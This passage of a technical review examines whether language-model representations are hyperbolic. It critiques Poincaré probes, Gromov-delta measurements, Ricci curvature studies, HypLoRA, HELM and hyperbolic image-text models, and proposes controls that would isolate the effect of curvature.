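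Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, described family trees and metro maps to Llama 3.1 8B in plain sentences. In the middle layers, the probe's distances had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true distances. The correlation was near zero in a copy of the model with random weights, and it fell as the trees and maps grew. Both studies show that flat probes can read branching structures in recent models, but neither tried a hyperbolic probe.

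### The Poincaré probe

Chen and colleagues kept the linear map and changed the distance. Chen and colleagues compute a predicted distance in three steps:

1. A matrix P turns the hidden state h into a vector v = Ph with 64 dimensions.
2. The exponential map places v inside the Poincaré ball, at exp₀(v) = tanh(‖v‖) · v/‖v‖. This point lies in the direction of v, and since tanh is always below 1, it never reaches the boundary.
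3. The squared hyperbolic distance between two words' points is the predicted tree distance.

The Poincaré probe also applies a second matrix inside the ball. This matrix helps with numerical stability but adds nothing in theory, because P could absorb it. In effect, the probe is a flat probe with a different formula for distance.

The hyperbolic distance from the centre to exp₀(v) is exactly 2‖v‖, however long v is, because the distance formula undoes the exponential map's apparent shrinking of long vectors. The map does change distances between points in different directions. For two perpendicular vectors of length 0.1, the hyperbolic distance is 0.284, almost exactly twice the flat distance of 0.141. At length 2, it is 7.31, while twice the flat distance is 5.66. So the probe behaves like a flat one near the centre and becomes more tree-like further out.

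The table gives the percentage of links recovered and the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank.

| Input to the probe | Links: flat | Links: hyperbolic | Correlation: flat | Correlation: hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Word order only | 48.9 | 45.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
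| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first two rows are controls whose inputs don't contain the sentence's grammar, and the hyperbolic probe scored no higher on them than the flat one. Chen and colleagues conclude that their probe is not simply a better parser that builds trees by itself. On BERT, the hyperbolic probe's lead over the flat one was larger for longer sentences, and it was better at finding the types of link that usually span many words.

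Chen and colleagues also varied the curvature. The hyperbolic probe scored best at a curvature of about −1, and its scores converged to those of the flat probe as the curvature approached 0, where the two formulas coincide. They say the results suggest that BERT's syntax may be more similar to a Poincaré ball than to flat space, but add that they "cannot conclude that the syntactic subspaces are indeed hyperbolic".

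### Other explanations for the higher score

The hyperbolic probe's lead over the flat probe was especially large with few dimensions, plausibly because flat space lacks room for the sentences' trees. The lead remained at 64 dimensions, where flat space has room for nearly every sentence's tree, so the flat probe's errors at that size must have another cause. For example, there may be no single linear map that puts the words of every sentence in the right places, or training may fail to find one.

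A flat experiment shows how much the training procedure matters. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the structural probe's squared distance with

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²),

where σ is a constant. This comes from the radial-basis function (RBF) kernel, a standard way to make a linear method nonlinear without adding parameters. They tested it on the last layer of multilingual BERT, together with regularisation, which keeps the entries of B small. The table gives the percentage of links recovered.

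| | Basque | English | Finnish | Korean | Tamil | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 58.4 | 58.0 | 59.9 | 68.6 | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| RBF probe | 61.0 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 61.7 |

The gains of 2.6 to 8.4 points are about as large as those of the Poincaré probe on BERT, though the models, layers and treebanks differ. White and colleagues infer that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly. However, the RBF distance always increases with ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖, so for a given B it puts all pairs of words in the same order as the linear probe does. The minimum spanning tree depends only on this order, so a linear probe with the RBF probe's matrix would recover the same links. The whole gain must therefore come from a better B found in training.

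One likely reason is that the RBF distance levels off for distant words, so training concentrates on close pairs, and directly linked words are the closest. White and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the RBF probe's rank correlations improved in only three of the six languages.

The same argument does not apply to the Poincaré probe, because its distances also depend on how far the words are from the centre, so it can rank pairs differently. It also improved the rank correlation on every layer of ELMo and BERT in the table. But changing the distance formula also changes the training loss, and the RBF results show that a different loss alone can raise scores by several points. The curvature sweep has the same weakness, because each curvature gives a different loss.

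An experiment in the appendix of Chen and colleagues' paper is further evidence that hyperbolic distance can be useful even when the input has no curvature. They inserted a GRU, a small network that reads a sentence word by word, before the distance calculation. With ELMo's context-free word vectors and joint training on distance and depth, the GRU raised the share of links recovered from 20.1% to 68.4% for the flat probe and from 19.3% to 74.1% for the hyperbolic one. The word vectors contain no information about the sentence, so the hyperbolic probe's 5.7-point lead cannot reflect a hyperbolic parse tree inside them. The GRU learned to build the trees, and it did so more successfully when its output went into hyperbolic space. The hyperbolic probe did not lead with every input. On ELMo's first layer, the flat probe scored 87.8% and the hyperbolic one 87.4%.

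A hyperbolic probe can also be more accurate than a flat one where there is no obvious tree. Chen and colleagues classified film reviews as positive or negative by measuring each word's distance to two learned points, one for each sentiment. At layer 9 of BERT-base, accuracy rose from 81.7% with flat distances to 84.9% with hyperbolic ones. At layer 10, it rose from 83.5% to 84.2%. They treat sentiment as a hierarchy with the two learned points at the top, but the labels only divide reviews into two classes.

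### Reasoning depth in DeepSeek and Qwen

The largest reported gap between the geometries comes from *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a 2026 workshop paper that compared two models with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an ordinary chat model. Both worked on 1,000 logic problems from PrOntoQA, a dataset in which each problem is a chain of one to five deductions. The probes mapped hidden states to five dimensions and predicted differences in reasoning depth. The author's own account, *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, gives these results for the last layer:

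| Model | Rank correlation: flat | Rank correlation: hyperbolic | Distance error: flat | Distance error: hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.488 | 0.967 | 0.562 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.139 | 0.104 |

Even in DeepSeek, the reasoning model, the flat probe measures reasoning depth very well through most of the network and fails only at the end. Its correlation was about 0.97 from layer 8 to layer 21, as high as the hyperbolic probe's at the last layer. It then fell to 0.842 at layer 23, recovered to 0.906 at layer 25 and dropped to 0.488 at layer 27.

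These results can't show an advantage for trees, because the targets are chains. Depths of 1 to 5 fit on a straight line without distortion in either geometry. The author recognises this and argues that the advantage must come from the structure of the hidden states. But suppose the hyperbolic probe is a linear map followed by the exponential map, as in Chen and colleagues' design, and that it arranges the depths along a diameter of the ball. The linear map then sends hidden states at two depths to a·e and b·e, where e is a fixed unit vector, and the hyperbolic distance between their points in the ball is 2|a − b|. A flat probe could predict the same distances by doubling the linear map. If it fails, either the hyperbolic probe uses an arrangement more complicated than a line, or the two procedures differ in some other way.

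Numerical handling is one possible explanation for the flat probe's failure. In single-precision arithmetic, tanh(‖v‖) rounds to 1 once ‖v‖ exceeds about 9, which puts the point at infinity. DeepSeek's hidden states have an average length of 782 at the last layer, so the study added spectral normalisation, which limits how much the linear map can stretch its input, and a step that rescales large distances. Rescaling can limit the effect of unusually long hidden states, which the exponential map alone doesn't do. The variance of the lengths roughly tripled between layers 25 and 27, so this protection may have mattered most where the flat probe failed. Length alone doesn't explain the failure, since the average was even higher at layer 25, at 1,333. Unless the flat probe had the same protection, the comparison measures the effect of that protection as well as the effect of curvature.

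The author attributes this to DeepSeek compressing its hidden states at the end. Their effective number of dimensions fell from 45.5 to 25.8 over the same layers, compared with 43.1 for Qwen at the last layer. But a chain needs only one dimension, so compression alone may not explain the result. Ridge regression could test whether depth can be predicted directly from the hidden state, and its exact solution would rule out training failures. If it also failed, the last layer would not encode depth linearly, but that would not show that it encodes depth hyperbolically.

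The choice of tokens affected the scores as much as the choice of geometry. At DeepSeek's last layer, the hyperbolic probe scored 0.871 when it read only words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", but 0.468 on the last token and 0.390 on an average over all tokens. The probes may also be detecting problem length rather than reasoning, since problems with more deductions tend to be longer. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy, entirely because of differences in their format. Such a confound would affect both hyperbolic and flat probes, so it would not explain the gap between their scores.

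### Controls that would isolate curvature

The obvious control is to remove the exponential map and keep everything else the same. *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* (2026) did this for models of images and text, and the flat versions classified images better on average in six of eight cases. These models have many other nonlinear layers, so removing the exponential map hardly limits what they can compute. In a linear probe, the exponential map and the hyperbolic distance are the only nonlinear parts, so removing them removes both curvature and nonlinearity.

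A fair flat control for a probe must therefore be nonlinear too. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) uses the same small neural network in both its probes and changes only the curvature. For the Poincaré probe, a flat control could still use tanh to map the vectors into the ball but measure Euclidean distances there. One could also extend the curvature sweep past zero to positive values, which correspond to a sphere. If a sphere improved the scores as much as hyperbolic space, the gain would not be due to tree structure. A flat probe whose loss gives more weight to close pairs would show how much of the gain comes from how the probe is trained.

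The unpublished project *HPS*, a code repository, compares hyperbolic and flat distance with everything else equal. Its probe applies a linear map to hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and learns one point for each of 14 categories of harmful request. With hyperbolic distance, the probe was no better at assigning requests to their categories, and in some cases worse, but it was better at ranking requests from the same category close together. If these results hold up, the better geometry depends on the task even when the hidden states are the same, so a probe's score alone cannot establish the geometry of those states.

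A more basic difficulty is that hidden states are lists of numbers, and the researcher chooses how to measure distance between them, just as the researcher chose the inner product for measuring angles. The Poincaré probe uses a hyperbolic distance by construction. To claim that the representation itself is hyperbolic, researchers would want evidence that the model's later computations depend on that distance, and getting it requires changing the hidden states as well as reading them.

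### Causal tests with hyperbolic interpolation

A probe's success on grammar can be a poor predictor of a model's behaviour. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared whether structural probes recovered the crucial link in difficult sentences with whether the model handled the grammar correctly. For most models, the two results differed in about 40 to 60% of cases.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method that tests a model's behaviour directly, called distributed alignment search. A researcher runs the model on two sentences that differ in one respect, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, and takes the hidden states b and s from the same place in the network. In the simplest version, which *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms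 in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies to syntax, the edit is

b′ = b + (a · s − a · b)a,

where a is a direction of length 1. The edit gives b the value that s has along a and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged. Training looks for the direction that makes the model respond as if it had read the other sentence.

*Roots for Verbs*, a talk at Heidelberg University, describes a hyperbolic edit that moves the hidden state part of the way along a geodesic in hyperbolic space instead of swapping a coordinate. On sentences from SyntaxGym, a set of grammatical tests, edits at the verbs had the strongest effects on the words that followed. But the verbs did not stand out in hyperbolic distance or in distance from the centre. The main verb is usually the root of a dependency tree, and a tree embedded in the usual way has its root near the centre of the ball, so this finding counts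 against such a layout even though the edits worked. The talk's abstract concludes that causal control can be "robustly non-linear and non-geometric".

The success of the edits is weak evidence in any case. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map between hidden states and variables can be arbitrarily complex, a perfect match always exists under reasonable assumptions, whatever the network computes. Nonlinear maps reached over 80% success even in models with random weights. The linear method can also mislead. *CausalGym* (2024) found that it could make a model produce arbitrary outputs, and that its lead over other methods shrank after a correction for this.

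A hyperbolic path is much more restricted than an arbitrary map, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. The talk's edits differ from standard ones in being both curved and partial. Flat edits can also be made partial by multiplying the change in b by a fraction between 0 and 1. Comparing curved and flat partial edits, in trained models and in models with random weights, would show whether the curved path contributes anything.

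## Measuring how tree-like the distances between hidden states are

Researchers can compute Gromov hyperbolicity from the distances between any set of hidden states, without labels or training, whereas a probe needs a reference tree to predict, such as a parse tree. Several papers report low values and conclude that language models have a hyperbolic structure, but random vectors with thousands of dimensions also give low values. The largest published study reports values too high for the distances it says it used.

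### Gromov's four-point test

Mikhail Gromov introduced the measure in 1987. Four points a, b, c and d can be split into two pairs in three ways, and adding the distances within the pairs gives three sums:

d(a, b) + d(c, d),  d(a, c) + d(b, d),  d(a, d) + d(b, c).

Delta (δ) is half the difference between the largest sum and the second largest. The delta of a larger set is the highest delta of any four of its points.

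In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so delta is zero. In the earlier tree of animals, owl and sparrow are 2 apart, as are dog and cat, which gives a sum of 4. Both ways of pairing each bird with a mammal give 4 + 4 = 8, because every bird is 4 from every mammal.

In a flat square with sides of length 1, the two diagonals add up to 2.83 and each pair of opposite sides adds up to 2. Delta is half the difference, or 0.41. A square twice as large has twice the delta, so to compare sets of different sizes, researchers divide delta by the diameter, which is the largest distance between any two points in the set. The diameter of the first square is its diagonal, √2, which gives a relative delta of 0.293. A square of any other size has the same relative delta.

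In the hyperbolic plane, relative delta shrinks as the figure grows. Suppose four points lie at distance r from the centre in perpendicular directions. For large r, opposite points are 2r apart and neighbours about 2r − 0.69, so delta stays near 0.69 as r grows. At r = 10, delta is about 3.5% of the diameter.

Papers define relative delta in two ways that differ by a factor of two. Some use δ divided by the diameter, while others, including *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), use 2δ divided by the diameter, a ratio that ranges from 0 to 1. On this doubled scale, the flat square has a relative delta of 0.586.

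### Measurements in language models

Menglin Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, measured delta to motivate HypLoRA, a method of fine-tuning models in hyperbolic space. They studied token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. They treated each prompt's embeddings as a set of points, computed delta from the straight-line distances between them, and averaged it over the prompts in each of four sets of arithmetic problems. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Enhancing LLM Complex Reasoning Capability through Hyperbolic Geometry* (2024), also covered the last layer. The table gives the range over the four sets on the doubled scale.

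| Model | Token embeddings | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.08–0.10 | 0.30–0.34 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.08–0.10 | 0.27–0.30 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.11–0.12 | 0.27–0.31 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.06–0.08 | 0.23–0.26 |

For comparison, Menglin Yang and colleagues give values of 0 for a tree, 0.40 for a citation network, 0.62 for a random graph and 0.99 for a sphere. They conclude that token embeddings have a strong tree-like structure. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, cite the low values as "compelling empirical evidence" that hyperbolic geometry suits language models.

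The workshop paper also reported that ordinary fine-tuning makes the last layer more tree-like. The later paper's results are mixed. Fine-tuning Gemma-7B lowered the value from 0.31 to 0.24 on one set of algebra problems but raised it from 0.22 to 0.32 on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning.

The largest study, *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Zhichao Yang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026), covers every layer of ten open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts about mathematics, code, commonsense and truthfulness. The researchers sampled 2,000 groups of four tokens for each prompt and layer, which produced 818,904 measurements in total. They divided δ by the diameter without first doubling δ. The table gives medians for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

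| Prompts | Embeddings | Middle layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| WinoGrande (commonsense) | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

In every model, the values were lower at the last layer than in the middle layers. Among the six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, last-layer medians ranged from 0.405 to 0.694. Model size made little consistent difference, but specialisation did. On code prompts, the median was 0.676 for the base model and 0.438 for the version trained for coding. Zhichao Yang and colleagues suggest that the middle layers have to represent too many kinds of relation to fit one tree, and that the last layers compress the result into something simpler.

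The two groups' results are hard to reconcile. Menglin Yang and colleagues found that token embeddings were more tree-like than the last layer, while the atlas shows the reverse for three of the four sets of prompts in the table. Differences in models and prompts are unlikely to explain a gap between about 0.1 and 0.9.

### The highest value that flat space allows

The atlas's values are too high to have come from its formula. Zhichao Yang and colleagues state that they used Euclidean (straight-line) distances, and in flat space relative delta cannot exceed 0.293, the value for a square.

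To see why, let p ≥ q be the two distances in the largest sum, M the second-largest sum, and D the diameter. Then δ = (p + q − M)/2.

The triangle inequality gives a first limit on δ. A detour between the two endpoints of p can pass through either of the other two points, and each detour is at least p long. Together, the two detours use the four distances in the two smaller sums, which total at most 2M. So 2p ≤ 2M, which gives M ≥ p and therefore δ ≤ q/2 ≤ D/2. The relative delta cannot exceed 0.5 for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality.

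Ptolemy's inequality gives a stricter limit for flat space of any dimension. It states that pq is at most the sum of two products, one for each of the other ways of pairing the points. The product of two numbers is never more than the square of half their sum, so each of these products is at most M²/4. This gives pq ≤ M²/2, or M ≥ √(2pq). There are two cases:

- If q ≤ p/2, then M ≥ p gives δ ≤ q/2 ≤ D/4.
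- If q > p/2, then M ≥ √(2pq) gives δ ≤ (p + q − √(2pq))/2. This expression grows with q until q = p, where it equals (1 − 1/√2)p, or 0.293p.

Since p is at most D, relative delta is at most 0.293, or 0.586 on the doubled scale.

The lowest median in any of the atlas's tables is 0.310, so every median exceeds the limit for the stated formula. The middle-layer values of about 0.995 exceed even 0.5, the limit for any distance. If the researchers doubled delta without saying so, most of the last-layer values would become possible, but 7 of the 24 medians for the larger models and all the middle-layer values would still exceed the doubled limit of 0.586.

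The paper does not link to code that would show what its program computed. One possible explanation involves the first token. In many language models, the first token's hidden state is far longer than the others through most of the middle layers, so it lies at a large distance R from every other token. A correct relative delta would then be close to 0, because R appears once in each of the three sums and cancels, while the diameter remains about R. But programs often compute delta from an intermediate quantity, the Gromov product (d(w, x) + d(w, y) − d(x, y))/2, which is almost R if w is the first token. A program that reported the largest Gromov product by mistake would give almost exactly 1 for every prompt, much like the values in the atlas's middle layers. This is a guess that the authors would have to confirm.

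The atlas's comparisons may still reflect a real difference between models. In a follow-up test on 50 code prompts, the coding model had a lower value than the base model on every prompt. The difference on model-generated code also persisted under three other distance measures. But until we know what the value measures, a lower value is not evidence that a layer is more tree-like, and the drop after the middle layers needs no explanation in terms of trees.

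The same limit applies to the HypLoRA values. Menglin Yang and colleagues describe values near 1 as a sign of flat structure, but points in flat space cannot score above 0.586 with the straight-line distances they used. Their sphere scored 0.99 because they measured distances along its surface. Four points evenly spaced around its equator score 1 that way, but with straight-line distances they form a flat square, so the 0.586 limit applies. A value of 0.1 is therefore less remarkable than the comparison with 0.99 suggests.

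### Random vectors also give a low delta

If all the points are equally far apart, the three sums are equal and delta is zero. The distances fit a tree exactly, but the tree is a star with every point attached directly to the centre, so it has no hierarchy. Random high-dimensional vectors come close to this case.

Gilbert and Yim (2024) show in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* that the average delta of random points from a normal distribution in flat space goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows. They warn that a low delta in such data might lead someone to wrongly conclude that the data came from a hyperbolic space.

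To estimate the size of this effect for a language model, suppose the entries of the vectors are independent and normally distributed. In n dimensions, the distance between two vectors then typically varies by 1/√(2n) of its average, which is 1.1% for n = 4,096. For four such vectors, the gap between the two largest sums averages about 0.85 times this variation, which gives a relative delta of about 0.005. But Menglin Yang and colleagues describe taking the highest delta among 1,000 sampled groups of four, which raises the expected result to about 0.02, or 0.04 on their doubled scale.

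The next table compares this baseline with other sets of points. For the tree of seven animals with a perpendicular direction for every edge, the highest delta comes from owl, bird, animal and dog.

| Points | δ / diameter | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Any tree, with path distances | 0 | 0 |
| Points at equal distances | 0 | 0 |
| Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions | about 0.02 | about 0.04 |
| Seven animals in flat space, straight-line distances | 0.037 | 0.073 |
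| Flat square | 0.293 | 0.586 |
| Loop of four nodes, with path distances | 0.5 | 1 |

The token embeddings of LLaMA3-8B, which have 4,096 dimensions, scored 0.06 to 0.08. This is about the same as the small hierarchy of animals, but also less than twice the score of random vectors. A more realistic random baseline would be higher, because real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, which has the same effect as having fewer dimensions. Random vectors that varied equally in about 1,400 directions would score roughly 0.07, and those that varied equally in about 650 would score roughly 0.10.

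Differences in vector length also affect the score. In LLaMA3-8B, the words that Menglin Yang and colleagues list have embeddings with lengths from 0.33 to 0.675. Four perpendicular vectors with lengths 0.33, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.675 score 0.02. The reported values for token embeddings are therefore close to what we would expect from vectors with no hierarchy.

The last-layer values of 0.23 to 0.34 are far above the 4,096-dimensional baseline, but a higher delta means that the distances are less tree-like. The rise from embeddings to last layer may also occur because the last layer concentrates its variation in fewer directions, whether or not they are less tree-like. The earlier study of reasoning depth in DeepSeek and Qwen found that hidden states near the end of the network had about 26 to 46 effective dimensions, and random vectors with 40 dimensions would score about 0.3.

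### Ricci curvature and random graphs

He, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *HELM*, used a different measure, Ricci curvature, to motivate a family of language models that work entirely in hyperbolic space. They computed the curvature of token embeddings from several existing models on 1,000 text samples from the RedPajama dataset. Most values were negative, and they varied widely. He and colleagues take this as a sign of hierarchies among the tokens.

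Ricci curvature is a local measure, unlike delta, which can compare points that are far apart. A finite set of points has no curvature in the usual sense, so researchers use a substitute, commonly Ollivier's. They link nearby points into a graph and take two linked points x and y. The curvature is 1 − W/d(x, y), where W is the average distance one must move x's neighbours to turn them into y's neighbours. It is negative if the neighbourhoods are further apart than the points.

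Links in a branching tree usually have negative curvature, but so do links in graphs without any hierarchy. For example, a large random graph in which every node has three links has few short loops, so the surroundings of almost every link look like part of a tree. For such a link, W is 5/3 and the curvature is −2/3. But the graph has no root, and no node is more general than another. Over longer distances, its many large loops make it very unlike a tree. Gilbert and Yim report that the delta of such graphs is close to half the diameter, the highest value possible for any distance measure.

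These random graphs still have a small average delta, because most pairs of nodes are almost equally far apart, as random vectors are. The same random graph can therefore look strongly tree-like by its Ricci curvature, not at all tree-like by its highest delta, and tree-like by its average delta. Random vectors with the same spread as token embeddings also produce negative Ricci curvature, which weakens the evidence it provides for a hierarchy among the embeddings.

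### Existing and missing controls

Menglin Yang and colleagues tested whether delta can detect trees in flat space. They used a small neural network to embed several graphs, including a tree, in flat space, and graphs with a higher delta tended to have embeddings with a higher delta. This supports the claim that tree-like data can give a low delta, but not the converse claim that the argument about language models relies on, that a low delta indicates tree-like data.

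Zhichao Yang and colleagues grouped prompts by length and found that length did not explain the main differences between models. They also compared trained models with an untrained one, but only for one architecture, one random initialisation and two sets of prompts. They describe the result as initial evidence that the measurements depend on what the model learned, but do not give the values. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because training also changes the lengths of the vectors and how many directions they vary in.

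The most useful missing control is a set of random vectors with the same covariance and lengths as the real hidden states. Neither group reports one, although it would need no new data from the models. A clearly lower delta for the hidden states than for the random vectors would be evidence of tree-like distances. For the atlas, the researchers would also have to correct or explain the formula first.

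Shuffling the labels was informative for the concept vectors in the output layer, but it cannot serve as a control here because delta stays the same when labels are swapped within a set. One can instead shuffle each coordinate separately across the tokens. This preserves the spread of each coordinate but breaks up any arrangement of the tokens that depends on several coordinates together.

Because delta ignores labels, it also cannot show which tree the distances fit. The points in these studies are the tokens of a prompt, such as the words and numbers of an arithmetic problem, and most do not belong to a common taxonomy. If their distances fit a tree, that tree could reflect grammar, word frequency or position in the text. To test for a concept hierarchy, researchers could measure the distances between nouns from WordNet, fit a tree to them and compare it with WordNet's own hierarchy. Shuffling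 the noun labels would then be a proper control, because it would destroy any real match between the two.

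## Models trained to use hyperbolic space

Measurements on ordinary language models have not settled whether their hidden states are curved. Some researchers instead build curvature into a model and check whether the model performs better. An improvement would show that curvature can help a model, but not that ordinary models are curved. It also would not show that the trained model uses the curvature, because its hidden states could all lie in a region of hyperbolic space small enough to be almost flat.

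The systems below use the Lorentz model, which describes the same space as the Poincaré ball but with one extra coordinate. For curvature −1, a point consists of an ordinary vector s and a number t = √(1 + ‖s‖²). Since s determines t, one can apply any linear map to s, recompute t and still have a point in hyperbolic space.

### HypLoRA, a hyperbolic adapter

LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices A and B, so that the output for an input x becomes Wx + BAx. HypLoRA, by Menglin Yang and colleagues, computes the added term in three steps:

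1. Map x into hyperbolic space, which stretches long vectors more than short ones.
2. Multiply s by BA and recompute t.
3. Map the result back to flat space and add it to Wx.

Many earlier hyperbolic layers return to flat space before multiplying. In an adapter, the maps would then cancel and leave ordinary LoRA.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models of 4 to 13 billion parameters with both methods, training the same share of parameters (about 1% or less). The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four sets of arithmetic problems and eight commonsense benchmarks.

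| Model | Arithmetic: LoRA | Arithmetic: HypLoRA | Commonsense: LoRA | Commonsense: HypLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 43.7 | 44.4 | – | – |
| LLaMA-13B | 51.0 | 51.5 | – | – |
| Gemma-7B | 68.6 | 71.2 | – | – |
| LLaMA3-8B | 71.9 | 74.2 | 80.8 | 84.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 73.7 | 77.8 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8 | 88.3 | 85.2 | 87.0 |

HypLoRA had a higher average than LoRA every time, although it did worse on MAWPS, one of the arithmetic sets, in five of the six models. The starting curvature also affected the results. For Gemma3-4B, the arithmetic average was 75.8% when training started from a curvature of −1 and 77.8% when it started from −2.

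These gains may have a simpler explanation than hierarchy. With the standard maps and curvature −1, step 1 gives s = sinh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖, and the added term comes out as a vector in the direction of BAx with length

arsinh( sinh(‖x‖) · ‖BAx‖/‖x‖ ).

For given A and B, HypLoRA therefore changes the length of LoRA's update but not its direction. Suppose BA shrinks two inputs, of lengths 1 and 3, to a tenth of their length. LoRA adds vectors of lengths 0.1 and 0.3, while HypLoRA adds vectors of lengths 0.12 and 0.88. A flat adapter that rescaled its update by the same formula would produce an identical update.

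Yang and colleagues also show that the added term depends on the length of the input vector, and they argue that this helps the model capture hierarchy. In LLaMA3-8B, the embeddings of words such as "animal" and "fruit" have an average length of 0.50, compared with 0.57 for more specific words such as "dog" and "apple". But the specific words are rarer in their data, and the shortest vectors belong to very common words such as "to" and "that". Length may therefore reflect frequency more than generality. A useful control would be a version of LoRA with a simple learned scaling that depends on length.

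The gains also do not follow the earlier measurements of tree-likeness. Of the four models with both results, Gemma-7B had the least tree-like embeddings and the largest gain in arithmetic, though four models are too few to establish a trend. HypLoRA leaves the original model frozen, so its success is not evidence about the geometry the model learned during its initial training.

### HELM, a language model without flat layers

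He and colleagues trained HELM from scratch with every hidden state in hyperbolic space. In an ordinary transformer, a token attends most to tokens whose key vectors have a large dot product with its query vector. HELM uses a squared distance instead, which for curvature −1 is

d² = 2(t_q t_k − s_q · s_k − 1),

where q marks the query and k the key. Smaller distances receive more attention. The formula still contains the ordinary dot product, s_q · s_k, and adds a term that depends only on the lengths of the two vectors.

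One version, HELM-MiCE, also contains small networks called experts, which operate in spaces of different curvature. For each token, a gate selects two experts out of four in the smaller model or eight in the larger one. One further expert processes every token. The selectable experts have curvatures between −0.1 and −2. The model rescales a token's vector to fit each expert's space and rescales the output afterwards.

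He et al. trained HELM and flat models of matching size on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, then tested them on five multiple-choice benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA, MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

| Parameters | Flat design | Average accuracy | Hyperbolic design | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 million | LLaMA | 23.3% | HELM-D | 24.0% |
| 120 million | DeepSeekV3 | 22.8% | HELM-MiCE | 24.2% |
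| 1 billion | DeepSeekV3 | 23.9% | HELM-MiCE | 24.9% |

HELM scored higher in 14 of the 15 comparisons. But none of these models is clearly better than guessing, which would average about 24% because CommonsenseQA has five answer options and the other benchmarks normally have four. Scores this close to chance can depend on accidents such as which answer letter a model favours. The largest gap, 4 points, is on OpenbookQA, which has 500 questions. With that many questions, the difference between two guessing models has a standard error of about 2.7 points. HELM also took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to train, so a comparison at equal compute would let the flat models train for longer.

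The evidence for mixing curvatures is weaker still. A version in which every expert had curvature −1 averaged 23.7%, while the mixture averaged 24.2%. Hyperbolic spaces of different curvature are scaled copies of one another, and in HELM's formulas an expert's weights can compensate for the change of scale. Different curvatures can therefore affect how easily an expert learns, but not which functions it can compute.

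### Image-text models with general concepts near the centre

CLIP, the standard flat-space model of images and text, learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. MERU, from 2023, does this in hyperbolic space and is meant to place general concepts near the origin and specific ones further out. A caption such as "a dog" fits many photographs, so it should be closer to the origin than any one of those photographs.

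MERU enforces this order by giving each caption an entailment cone, a region that opens away from the origin. A training loss penalises the model when an image lies outside its caption's cone. HyCoCLIP also trains on parts of images, each with its own caption, and treats a part as more general than the whole scene. PHyCLIP splits the representation into 64 separate hyperbolic spaces.

In *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) audited seven released models from these three families. They also trained new copies on 13.1 million image-caption pairs so they could change one setting at a time.

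### Testing whether curvature has any effect

A model's curvature alone does not show whether its geometry differs from flat space. The Earth's surface is curved, but a map of a single town can ignore this. What matters is how far the points spread relative to the curvature. For curvature −c, Kim and colleagues measured this as u = √c · ‖s‖. From u they calculated

H(u) = u / arsinh(u),

which is the circumference of a hyperbolic circle divided by that of a flat circle with the same radius. H is 1 in flat space, 1.10 at u = 0.84 and 1.135 at u = 1. On the circle of radius 10 discussed earlier, where hyperbolic space had ample room for a binary tree, H is about 1,100.

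Across the released models, the largest u for any of 500 test images was 0.37, which gives H = 1.022, so curvature changed these lengths by at most 2.2%. Kim and colleagues also compared distances between pairs of points in MERU and HyCoCLIP, and found that 95% of the hyperbolic distances were within 0.26% of the flat ones. At this scale, hyperbolic space has almost none of the extra room that makes it suitable for trees.

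The training code keeps c from falling below 0.1, and c is at this limit in the released models. When Kim and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.001, HyCoCLIP's c fell to about 0.009. Its vectors became about three times as long, so u only fell from 0.202 to 0.195. Accuracy rose on some standard tests and fell on others, mostly by a point or less.

### Why the cones do not enforce an order

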